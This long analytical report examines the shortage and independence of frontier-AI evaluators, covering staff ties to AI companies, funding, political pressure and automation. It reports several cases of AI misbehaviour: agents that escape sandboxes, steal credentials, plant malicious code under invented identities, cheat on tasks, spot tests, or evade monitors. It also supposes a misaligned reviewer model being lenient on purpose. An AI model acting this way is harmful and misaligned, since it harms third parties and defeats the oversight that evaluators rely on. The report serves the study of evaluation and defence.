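| EU AI Office | Missed its 2025 hiring target | Can demand access | More posts expected in 2027 | Legal powers since August 2026 | Staff, largely because of hiring rules; fair |
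| US Commerce Department's testing centre (CAISI until its 2026 renaming as CAISSI) | Few funded posts | Voluntary, on unpublished terms | $10 million a year | Limited | Money; good |
| Audit firms | Governance and security staff available, evaluators scarce | Depends on each contract | Clients pay | Illinois audits compulsory from 2028 | Probably evaluators when deadlines coincide; weak |

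## Independence when the experts come from a few employers

Many of the best candidates for an audit firm that needs experienced evaluators work, or recently worked, at the companies it would audit. Hiring them adds expertise but may reduce the firm's independence, meaning its freedom from financial, career and political pressure over its findings.

An assessor is financially independent if it has no financial stake in what it finds. It has career independence if the people doing the work don't need the goodwill of the company being assessed to get their next job. It is politically independent if it can publish a finding that the government dislikes, and no official can alter the finding or dismiss its author for it.

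An assessor can have some kinds of independence without the others. A tenured professor who owns $500,000 of Google shares has career and political independence but a financial reason to go easy on Google. An official who owns no shares and plans to stay in the civil service has financial and career independence, but a minister may suppress the official's report. An evaluator at a non-profit may own no shares and answer to no minister, but hope to work at Anthropic next year.

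METR's rules protect it best against financial pressure. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by employees of frontier companies or at their direction. But Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one of the people who worked on METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic.

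### From scarce skills to company ties

If people learn to evaluate frontier models mostly inside a few companies, outside bodies have to hire from those companies. The people they hire may still own shares in their former employer, have friends there or hope to return, and these ties may make them lenient. A shortage of evaluators would then make outside checks less trustworthy as well as less frequent.

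The careers of several leading evaluators fit this account. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Barnes and Cunningham of METR both came from OpenAI. The head of another evaluator, Guidelight, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, the first part of the same critique (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

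People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's testing centre, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic. Rishi Sunak, who founded the British institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic later that year. Two prominent cases don't show how often this happens, but an official who works closely with AI companies can reasonably expect that one of those companies might someday offer them a job.

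Company experience is less necessary than these careers suggest. UK AISI's interim director came from an intelligence agency, and METR has hired doctoral graduates and some of its own contractors. But such recruits can hardly learn how unpublished training methods and internal safeguards work without having worked at the companies, and evaluators need that knowledge most when judging a company's claims about its own safety. Company veterans are therefore most likely to hold the senior posts, where someone decides how strongly to word a conclusion and where a conflict of interest does the most harm.

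### Shares, friends and the next job

Shares are the most obvious tie to an employer. New employees at Anthropic must stay six months before any of their shares vest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned over safety in September 2026 after four months, left with none and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. He still owned shares in his previous employer, OpenAI.

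The effect of a stake in a rival is hard to predict. A finding that embarrasses Anthropic might raise the value of OpenAI, but one that persuades legislators to restrict the whole industry would probably lower the value of both.

Former employees cannot always sell their shares when they want to. Barnes has written that she would have sold her OpenAI shares sooner, but could sell only intermittently. OpenAI did not allow her to donate the shares or give them to another employee, so in September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 per cent of her equity in the company. The pledge removed most of her personal stake in OpenAI's success, though she could not have sold all her shares at the time.

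Evaluators can declare shares in a company more easily than friendships with its staff. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some company staff. Gyges, who quotes this disclosure, thinks that METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard of independence for accountants. The field is so small that most specialists know one another, so that standard might disqualify most of the people able to do the work. A friend inside a company can also tell an evaluator which questions to ask, but the evaluator may then have to criticise a safeguard that the friend built.

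The hope of a future job at the company under review may compromise an evaluator's independence more than owning its shares. Suppose an evaluator earns $400,000 a year and sees a 20 per cent chance of spending three years at the company on $1 million a year. The extra $600,000 a year makes that prospect worth 0.2 × 3 × $600,000, or $360,000. If a harsh report would halve the chance, writing it costs the evaluator $180,000 on average. A colleague who owns $2 million of the company's shares loses only $20,000 if the report lowers the share price by 1 per cent. In this example, requiring evaluators to sell their shares would not remove the larger incentive to write a mild report.

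The example assumes that companies avoid hiring their critics, but they may seek them out, because an evaluator who finds flaws that everyone else missed has shown the skill a company wants. In that case, the hope of a job encourages thorough work, although an evaluator might still word the findings more politely.

Secrecy makes researchers' ties to developers harder to notice. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer METR is working with, so a colleague who knows that one of them is discussing a job with that developer may not realise that it matters.

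People who leave a company usually still have a duty of confidentiality to it, which limits what a new employer gains from hiring them. Barnes thought that suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would be "totally against OpenAI's interests". But a company has a stronger reason to protect the technical details of an unreleased model, which are often what an evaluator most wants to know.

### Whether the ties change findings

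Researchers have studied staff moves in financial auditing for much longer. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it had hired many accountants from its auditor, Arthur Andersen. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002, bars a firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit for the firm during the previous year.

The studies disagree about how much harm such moves do. *Former Audit Partners and Abnormal Accruals* (Menon and Williams, 2004) found that companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director reported larger abnormal accruals, which are accounting entries that rest on managers' judgement and exceed what the business would normally require. Researchers treat them as a sign of manipulation. Lennox (2005) found that companies whose executives had ties to the audit firm were more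 likely to receive a clean audit opinion. But Geiger, North and O'Connell (2005) found no sign that companies that hired finance executives from their auditor manipulated their earnings more than others.

These results support caution about staff moves, but they cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect for AI. They mostly concern auditors who went to work for a client and then dealt with their old colleagues, whereas the worry about METR is that its staff may come from AI companies or want to join them. Accounting researchers can also compare thousands of companies that publish accounts in the same format. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and their assessors write a few reports a year, each in a different format.

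METR's published findings count against the simplest version of the argument, that company ties produce flattering reports. In November 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, METR reported that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's chief executive had himself called for a slowdown, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). METR's October review had already found Anthropic's case against misalignment far from adequate.

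Evaluators who reach harsh conclusions may still have felt pressure, because they might have written a harsher report without it. METR admits that pressure affected its trial assessment of four companies in early 2026. Because its work depends on good relationships with companies, it let participants withdraw silently and challenged relatively few of the redactions they requested. It also removed some interesting supporting details without marking every removal. These concessions stem from METR's need for access, so it would probably have made them even if none of its staff had ever worked for an AI company.

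### Leaving for METR

Some company researchers do not let the prospect of lost pay decide where they work. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. He said former colleagues felt trapped, because less conscientious people might replace them if they stopped, and they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He doubted that governments would find the will to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies could see what was happening inside them. He wanted to show that independent checks were possible, so that the companies' incentives would change.

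Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team at about the same time and also joined METR. According to IT之家's *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026), a Chinese report of his public statement, he had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and turned down Anthropic and OpenAI. He thought AI had a frighteningly high chance of causing great harm within five years, and that nobody yet knew how to keep AI safe once it could help build its own successors. At METR he planned to study the causes of misalignment and whether existing safeguards were adequate.

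Engels's choice shows that scarcity can also protect independence, because a person with three offers does not need to please any one employer. If a company stops cooperating with an evaluator because of a harsh report, the evaluator's staff can expect to find work elsewhere, perhaps at a rival. An accountant whose firm loses its largest client may have much more trouble finding another job.

Someone who leaves a company over safety concerns may read ambiguous evidence as alarming, and may want a report to justify leaving. METR's best guess that Anthropic's risk was low in July 2026 suggests that its reviewers can resist this. A company that disliked a finding could still use the reviewers' public statements against them. The best protection is a team whose members joined for different reasons, which is hard to build when few people are qualified.

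Axios noted that other researchers who had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. The people freest to leave and criticise an employer may therefore be those who have already made money there, and some of them may still own its shares.

### Who pays the assessors

METR refuses cash from the companies, but it still depends on them for large amounts of free use of their models. In March 2026 a thief used up $600,000 of credits, which gives some idea of the scale. Gyges argues that METR is not independent if it accepts tokens worth millions of dollars. The tokens do not enrich anyone at METR, but METR could not test models nearly as thoroughly without them.

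Gyges also traces donations to people with a financial interest in Anthropic. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety work, are investors in Anthropic, and METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR but concedes that this is unproven. If the grant was part of the $71 million that METR announced in August, it was about a seventh of the total, so losing it would hurt METR but not stop its work.

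Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, accepts gifts that METR refuses. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. The gifts were unrestricted, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. A report that sharply reduced Anthropic's value would still reduce the wealth of the donors who provided almost a third of Transluce's revenue.

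Other evaluators charge the companies they assess. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks for a fair market price, refuses payment that depends on the result, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off its evaluation. Apollo accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. A fee is easier to see than a chain of donations, and it lets an evaluator pay staff without waiting for philanthropic funding. The weakness is that the client decides whether to hire the evaluator again.

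In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thought pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. That would exclude some former employees from assessing Anthropic until they had sold their shares.

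AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further than a ban on payment by result. It says that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators they let in, or have other significant business with them. A large consultancy that evaluated a company's models would fail the last condition if it also earned substantial sums from selling or installing them.

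A rival of the company being evaluated can also have a financial interest in the evaluator. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. According to Bak-Coleman, the forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still held, but would not prohibit the arrangement on that ground alone. Public announcements do not indicate whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An evaluator whose investor and client are rivals has reasons to please both. These incentives may partly cancel out, but they give neither company much reason to trust the evaluator with secrets.

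### A few assessors for everyone

METR has run pilot assessments with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. In October 2025, it published reviews of work by OpenAI and Anthropic within five days of each other. It also has a small contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems, and it works with UK AISI, one of its donors. A government that distrusts a company's tests may therefore end up consulting people who helped design them or have already reviewed them.

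A second opinion is most useful when it can go wrong in different ways from the first. If two assessors each miss 20 per cent of serious flaws and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent of the flaws escape both. But if half of each assessor's misses come from a weakness in a test they both use, they miss those 10 per cent together and about 1 per cent more by coincidence, so about 11 per cent escape. The second assessor then catches less than half of the flaws the first missed, instead of four-fifths.

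Bak-Coleman found the same people at several of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve member organisations. One METR board member and former chief operating officer, for example, had been a founding adviser at Transluce. People who have worked together may agree on which risks deserve attention before anyone runs a test. If most of them worry mainly about losing control of AI, an ordinary failure in access management might go unexamined at every company.

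An evaluator's dependence on access also affects everyone who relies on its reports. If METR softened its wording to keep one company's cooperation, regulators and insurers who relied on its report would share the error without knowing it. If a company refused METR further access, many readers would lose their main outside source at once.

Concentration has some advantages. A single evaluator can apply the same methods to several companies, which makes their results easier to compare. It may also be able to insist on better terms, particularly when companies need an outside assessor by a fixed date. METR is less dominant than its reputation suggests, since UK AISI has far more technical staff and Anthropic also uses SecureBio and Accenture. But these organisations have different specialities, so there may still be only one or two capable assessors for a particular risk.

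The open letter asks each company to admit several evaluators with different expertise and to let them report where they disagree. This would take few extra people if the evaluators divided the subjects between them. Finding a shared blind spot would require two teams to examine the same subject, which would take twice as many people. Fewer would be needed if the second team repeated only the few tests on which the conclusion depends, using tools it had built itself.

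### Political independence in Washington

Government evaluators answer to politicians, even though they do not need a company's money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

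The centre still has no permanent leader. It has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some critics fear that the White House might alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps a larger budget.

Both outcomes are possible, and outsiders would struggle to tell them apart while the centre publishes nothing. By contrast, the government's car safety agency publishes its crash-test data, so a university engineer can check whether a rating matches the result. Some AI test results would be dangerous to release in full, but the centre could publish a summary of its methods and conclusions, as it used to do for some systems.

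A reporting line to the head of government does not by itself determine whether an institute is independent. In Britain, Leung advises the prime minister on AI while serving as UK AISI's chief technology officer, and the government is moving the institute into the prime minister's department. The institute still publishes research, but if it disagreed with the prime minister over a model, Leung would be on both sides. The American arrangement looks weaker mainly because it combines an informal reporting line with public silence and the dismissal of a director within days.

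Scarcity makes political pressure more damaging. An evaluator who could earn several times as much at a company may resign instead of defending an unwelcome finding. Such evaluators don't depend on the centre for their careers, but each resignation leaves it with fewer people able to notice if someone changes a report. A government that wants compliant findings does not have to dismiss anyone if the people most likely to object leave on their own.

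### What the remedies cost in people

Disclosure takes an evaluator a few hours, but the current rules require too little of it. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the company or its direct competitors, so METR could answer "No" for the employee who was in job talks with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks anyway, and Bak-Coleman relies on its account of them. Bak-Coleman also found that METR's checklist for its trial assessment, which covered OpenAI, omitted Cunningham's recent job there. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. If the AEF-1 checklist covered the same period and included job talks, it would require disclosure in both cases without taking anyone off the work.

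Readers of a disclosure still have to guess how much the conflict of interest mattered, so some professions also limit what a person with a conflict may do. Suppose an evaluation body has twelve senior staff. Three left Anthropic within the past four years, three left OpenAI, three left Google, and three have never worked for an AI company.

| Rule | Staff who can assess Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | Staff who can assess Meta |
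|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 12 | 12 |
| Nobody assesses a recent employer | 9 | 12 |
| Nobody assesses a recent employer or its competitors | 3 | 3 |

The strictest rule excludes three-quarters of the senior staff. The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology use a less wasteful rule for their medical guidelines. They count ties to a competing manufacturer as relevant, but they let people with such ties join the discussion and bar them only from voting on the recommendations the ties affect. Under that rule, all twelve evaluators could examine a model, and the three without ties would decide the report's conclusions. Those three would need enough experience to overrule their colleagues, so senior people from outside the companies are especially valuable.

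Divestment takes no working time, but it may put off candidates who expect their shares to rise. It also requires a functioning market for the shares, as Barnes's experience shows. Former employees can sell much more easily once a company lists its shares, subject to any temporary restrictions after the listing. A rule could therefore require people to sell listed shares immediately and to make a binding promise to sell unlisted shares at the next opportunity. People inside the companies who judge whether a model is safe to release often hold shares too, and some in the field think they should also sell.

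Waiting periods are much more expensive. Someone who finished a two-year post at the top of UK AISI's pay scale and had to stay on that salary for another year before joining a company at $1 million would lose roughly $800,000, on top of the $1.6 million given up during the post. The institute could instead pay leavers to wait at home. If ten a year wanted to join AI companies, their salaries would cost £1.45 million, or about 2 per cent of its budget, but ten trained evaluators would be idle for a year. A ban limited to companies the evaluator had personally assessed would keep most of the benefit while letting them join other companies immediately.

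Making new hires wait before they can evaluate their former employer's models wastes knowledge. If METR kept Benton from working on Anthropic's models for a year, much of what he knew about its methods would be out of date by the time he could use it. In the meantime, he could still work on other companies' models and brief colleagues on anything his duty of confidentiality allowed.

Pooled funding requires few evaluators and addresses the most direct financial pressure on them. If an independent board chose evaluators and paid them from a common fund, much like the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse, a company could not punish a harsh report by hiring someone else. The board would need at least a few members who can tell good evaluators from bad ones. The fund would not reduce the pressure on evaluators who hope to work for the companies they assess.

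Rotation takes more staff time because each new team has to learn a company's systems. If six people need a month to do that, changing assessors every year at all six companies that signed the White House accord would use three person-years annually, a quarter of the 12 that their four-month audits would take. Rotation also carries a risk. Carcello and Nagy (2004), in *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting*, found that accounting fraud was more likely in the first three years of an auditor's work for a client, and found no evidence of more fraud after long relationships. It may be better to keep the same organisation and change the person who signs the report. American law already requires financial auditors to change their lead partner after five years.

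Inspecting auditors' work could reveal leniency that disclosing their conflicts of interest would not, but most of the inspectors would come from the same few employers as the auditors. Checking for conflicts requires different skills. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its staff's ties and publish the result. Accountants can examine share registers, job offers and donors without knowing anything about language models, so such a review would take almost no time from the people who test models.

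## Substitution: how far AI systems can replace scarce staff

AI systems might save evaluators a good deal of time by doing some of the testing, and security teams already use them to find flaws in software. Their effect on demand for staff depends on how completely they do the job. Some tools replace a worker because they do the whole job well enough that nobody has to check each result. Others make skilled workers more productive by doing part of the job, but leave the rest to those workers, who must be able to tell a good result from a bad one.

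Suppose an organisation carries out ten evaluations a year, and each takes 80 hours of junior work and 20 hours of senior work. An AI system then takes over all the junior work, while the seniors still judge the results. Evaluations now cost less, so companies and governments may ask for more of them:

| Case | Evaluations a year | Junior hours | Senior hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 800 | 200 |
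| AI does the junior work | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| AI does the junior work and demand triples | 30 | 0 | 600 |
| As above, and checking the AI adds 10 senior hours to each evaluation | 30 | 0 | 900 |
| AI does the junior work and half the senior work, and demand triples | 30 | 0 | 300 |

If demand triples, total human hours fall from 1,000 to 600, but the organisation needs three times as many senior hours. Senior staff were already the scarce group, so the shortage gets worse even though AI does 80 per cent of the work on each evaluation. The shortage eases only if AI cuts the senior hours per evaluation faster than the number of evaluations grows.

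### Testing models

AI systems are now very good at programming tasks whose answers a computer can check. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. Evaluators do a lot of programming, so these models can take over much of their routine work.

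Models are much weaker at inventing tests. METR asked them to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. However, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, after rating every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to predict when models will write tests that evaluators can use.

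People have to write more tests as models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The tasks were not enough to establish one, and METR said it would need to develop more hard tasks.

Much of the labour in a hard test goes into the human comparison. AI cannot replace the people being timed, because the purpose is to find out how long people take. For its original measure, METR collected more than 800 timed attempts, which took skilled people 2,529 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200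 hours, about 80 working weeks, and could easily cost more than $1 million. In a discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one participant said that several researcher-years had already gone into such work and that the results were still incomplete.

METR can estimate the human times instead, and Faisal reports that most of the times in the November suite are estimates. Estimates are less precise, however. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value of a horizon estimated at 27 hours could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

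Running the tests looks easier to automate, and UK AISI has offered Inspect, its evaluation software, for free since 2024. METR runs each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs. This takes a day in theory but at least one to two weeks in practice, because staff have to set up access to the model, choose a scaffold, restart runs when the infrastructure breaks and repair faulty tasks. In the podcast episode *Are we there yet*, Fradkin recounts a METR member's estimate that each new model takes about 25 hours of staff time, and perhaps 60 in difficult cases. Even at 60 hours, one person could cover about 30 models a year. Using an existing test therefore takes few people compared with building a new one.

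The strongest models also need monitoring while they run. UK AISI gave AI agents internet access and switched off their safety filters for a series of hacking tests. *Anthropic and Meta Agents be Hackin', Agentic Incident Response Notebooks*, an issue of the security newsletter tl;dr sec, reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to win over the maintainer. Nobody can follow every step of 122 runs as they happen. METR's *Notes* describe a monitor that checks each action and can block it, and the remaining gaps in the evidence that it works.

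Reading transcripts is the task on which AI has replaced the most staff time. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 transcripts would take a person 250 hours, ten times the METR member's lower estimate of staff time. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag runs in which a model may have cheated. Staff flag others by hand, and several people check the flagged runs before METR changes a score. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reported that AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. Petri, a free tool Anthropic released in October 2025, automates more of the work. One model probes the model under test and another scores the conversation, while researchers decide what to look for.

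In November 2026, METR used AI investigators to examine 19 tests of alignment, meaning how a model behaves, and 36 tests of capability. METR found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake. A model that recognises a test of its behaviour may behave better than usual, so this work helps evaluators decide which results to trust.

Judging what a result means is still mostly human work. When METR gave Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first. In the November update, models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America attributes this weakness to training, which has improved models most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Training is harder to apply where success is ill-defined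 or takes a long time to confirm.

ErnestScribbler's check of METR's method is a good example of a skilled person using AI to do more. AI wrote practically all of the code, while ErnestScribbler developed the ideas with the AI and wrote the article alone. The analysis still couldn't settle whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, because only METR had the data. If it had, that might change the doubling time.

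METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic had the chance to edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. Designing and interpreting evaluations is a kind of AI research, so a model that can't replace AI researchers probably can't replace senior evaluators either.

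### Protecting software

Automation has gone furthest in finding software flaws. In a talk published by the conference organizer AI Engineer, a speaker from Anthropic described a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects that produced 23,000 candidate flaws, of which Anthropic rated 6,200 as high or critical. At last count, the company had reported 1,600 to the software's maintainers, who had fixed about 100. The speaker said that finding flaws was now straightforward and that the bottleneck had moved to confirming, ranking and fixing them. Spending an hour on each of the 23,000 candidates would take more than 11 person-years.

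GitHub has had a similar experience on a smaller scale. Its *How to scan for vulnerabilities* says an AI-powered system had led the company to report more than 80 flaws, about 20 of which were public at the time of writing. In both cases, AI created work for people who understand the software well enough to repair it.

False alarms add to that work. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) tested AI coding agents on 11 large open-source web applications. Claude Code found 46 real flaws, but only 14 per cent of its reports were correct, so reviewers had to dismiss about 280 false ones.

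The security team at Figma, which makes design software, got much better results in 2026 from an AI system for finding security flaws in code, but this took considerable human effort. According to tl;dr sec's summary of the team's own account, staff labelled by hand the false alarms from eight weeks of code changes, which raised the share of correct reports from 15 to 80 per cent. In a test on 66 real flaws that human reviewers and older scanning tools had missed, the system caught 50, or 75.8 per cent. A search of Figma's ten-year-old code then found more than 100 unknown flaws, two of them critical.

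These are the team's own figures, and companies are more likely to publish successes than failures. They also come from a system that security engineers built and corrected for code they knew well. Another company could copy the design but would still need people who could tell which alarms were false. In *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (2026), the login-software company Okta likewise reports that it got its best results when human experts and AI agents worked together.

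A second AI system can do some of the checking. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, says ordinary coding agents pursue one hypothesis at a time and run out of working memory after covering a small part of a large codebase. Its engineers recommend using one model to find flaws and a different one to confirm them. Figma runs Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex side by side because each catches flaws that the other misses.

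AI can also write the repairs. Google DeepMind's CodeMender looks for the cause of a flaw, writes a patch and tests it in isolation. Tl;dr sec reports that Google's engineers review every patch by hand during the trial phase, and that the system so far covers memory errors in C and C++. Automated tests alone are a poor guide to whether a repair is acceptable. In March 2026, METR found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed the tests in a popular benchmark.

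In day-to-day defence, AI saves staff time more than it reduces the number of staff needed. Figma's agents investigate security alerts by searching logs and past incidents. InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* (2026) reports that calls to the person on duty fell by 20 per cent and that engineers resolve complex alerts about 70 per cent faster, cutting a three-hour investigation to less than an hour. But the company still needs someone on duty at all hours to answer the remaining calls.

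This could matter most to small teams. A non-profit evaluator with one security engineer can't cover its systems as thoroughly as a large company can, and an agent that does most of the searching gives that engineer more time for prevention. RAND set its SL3 minimum of two dozen security staff in 2024, before such tools existed, so a smaller team may now be able to do the same work.

### Fewer juniors now, fewer seniors later

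MATS Research found that experienced people gain more from AI than beginners do. Some teams at frontier AI companies told its interviewer that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years and that agents now build entire features. Senior engineers noticed and corrected badly designed AI code, while juniors often accepted it and kept building on it until someone had to rewrite it.

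MATS's interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people with research taste and strategic judgement. Most technical organisations expected people who create new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over running experiments day to day. This would reverse their preference in late 2025 for people who could carry out an established programme.

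The tasks that AI takes over first are often the ones that teach junior staff the job. Someone who has read several hundred transcripts has seen many ways a model can cheat, and knows what to look for when a score seems too good. If AI reads the transcripts, the evaluation organization saves money this year, but nobody gains that experience.

Limits on supervision already slow the growth of evaluation teams, and weaker demand for juniors would slow it further. In the earlier worked example, the number of seniors grew by 36 per cent a year when each trained three juniors. If each trained only one, it would grow by 14 per cent a year, from ten to 15 in three years. An individual employer has little reason to prevent this, because it pays for the training and the trainee may then leave for a competitor. Each organisation does better by letting others train the seniors it will need.

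AI may also make training faster. A junior can ask an AI system to explain unfamiliar code, which saves a senior's time. If training took two years instead of three, one junior per senior would give growth of 22 per cent a year, still below the original 36 per cent. Evaluators could also have juniors reread a sample of the transcripts that AI has reviewed. That would teach the juniors and test the AI, though it would use up some of the savings.

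MATS's evidence is employers' forecasts. MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, though its author has the impression that they were right in direction. Models have improved a great deal since the late-2025 interviews, and they may no longer make some of the mistakes that juniors let through then. In that case juniors would do better with the tools, but employers would have even less need to hire them.

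### Could better models end the shortage?

If AI soon surpasses human researchers, the loss of training hardly matters. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human research team without AI. The forecast moved earlier after METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

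The trend in METR's measurements makes this view hard to dismiss. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. If an evaluator hires a junior today and trains them for three years, AI might be doing the job before the training ends.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes such forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their own work. According to Faisal, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, at an 80 per cent success rate. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

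METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares its human testers to new hires who know little about the project, whereas much real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a company's systems. Evaluation and security involve both kinds of work. AI is therefore likely to replace the person who programs a well-specified test long before it replaces the person who decides whether the test measures the right thing. Greater ability alone may still not be enough, because some of the work is checking AI systems that people don't yet trust.

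An evaluator might use one Claude model to read the transcripts of a newer one. The older model may be among the few able to follow what the newer one did, but the two have probably had similar training. If both treat a particular shortcut as legitimate, the older model will pass every run that uses it. A misaligned reviewer might also be lenient on purpose. In 2025, METR found in experiments that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to hide things from AI monitors, but that small models could learn to evade larger ones. Neither result shows how a model would judge another with similar training.

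People can check the reviewer by reading a random sample of the runs it passed. If a fraction m of those runs contains cheating that it missed, and a person reads n of them, then:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − m)^n

If an AI reviewer missed cheating in 2 per cent of the runs, a person has to read 149 of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding a case. At 15 minutes each, that takes about 37 hours. If it missed cheating in 0.5 per cent, the person has to read 598, which takes about 150 hours. This assumes that the person recognises cheating when they see it, which takes experience. Long transcripts also take much more than 15 minutes to read.

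An AI reviewer from another developer would share fewer weaknesses with Claude, but Anthropic would have to let a competitor's model read transcripts from an unreleased Claude. A model run on the evaluator's own machines avoids that problem, though it may not be capable enough to follow the newest models. Relying on the developer's own model also weakens the evaluator's independence, since the company under review would supply the reviewer.

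In March 2026, a thief stole METR's key through a security hole in AI-written software. A review system as good as Figma's, which caught 50 of 66 flaws in testing, might well have caught this one. But a researcher in a hurry who skips human review may skip automated review too.

Growth in the volume of code can also offset the gains from AI review. Suppose AI lets a company write four times as much code with the same number of flaws per line, and the company adds an AI reviewer that catches 75.8 per cent of the flaws that earlier checks miss. The number of flaws that get through is then 4 × 0.242, or 97 per cent, of what it was before. To reduce it further, the company needs a better reviewer or code with fewer flaws to begin with. Figma built rules into its coding agents, which cut one type of error by about half.

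Requiring a person's final approval does not always help. InfoQ reports that researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found six AI coding assistants that malicious code could trick while the user saw a harmless-looking approval request, so the user would have approved an action without knowing what it was. Designing approval systems that show the user what is about to happen still takes an engineer who understands both security and AI agents.

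### Attackers have the same tools

Attackers also use AI, which reduces the advantage defenders gain from it. Hacktron used a commercial model to break into OpenAI, and the July attack on Hugging Face shows how far AI agents can get by themselves. According to Tl;dr sec, an agent escaped its test environment, stole 136 credentials and used one of them to add 181 machines to Hugging Face's private network over four days.

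*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), a guide from Google's security business Mandiant, reports that the average time from the release of a patch to the first attack on the flaw had fallen to minus seven days. On average, then, the first attack came a week before the patch. This leaves defenders little time to confirm a report and write a patch by hand, though it doesn't prove that attackers are using AI.

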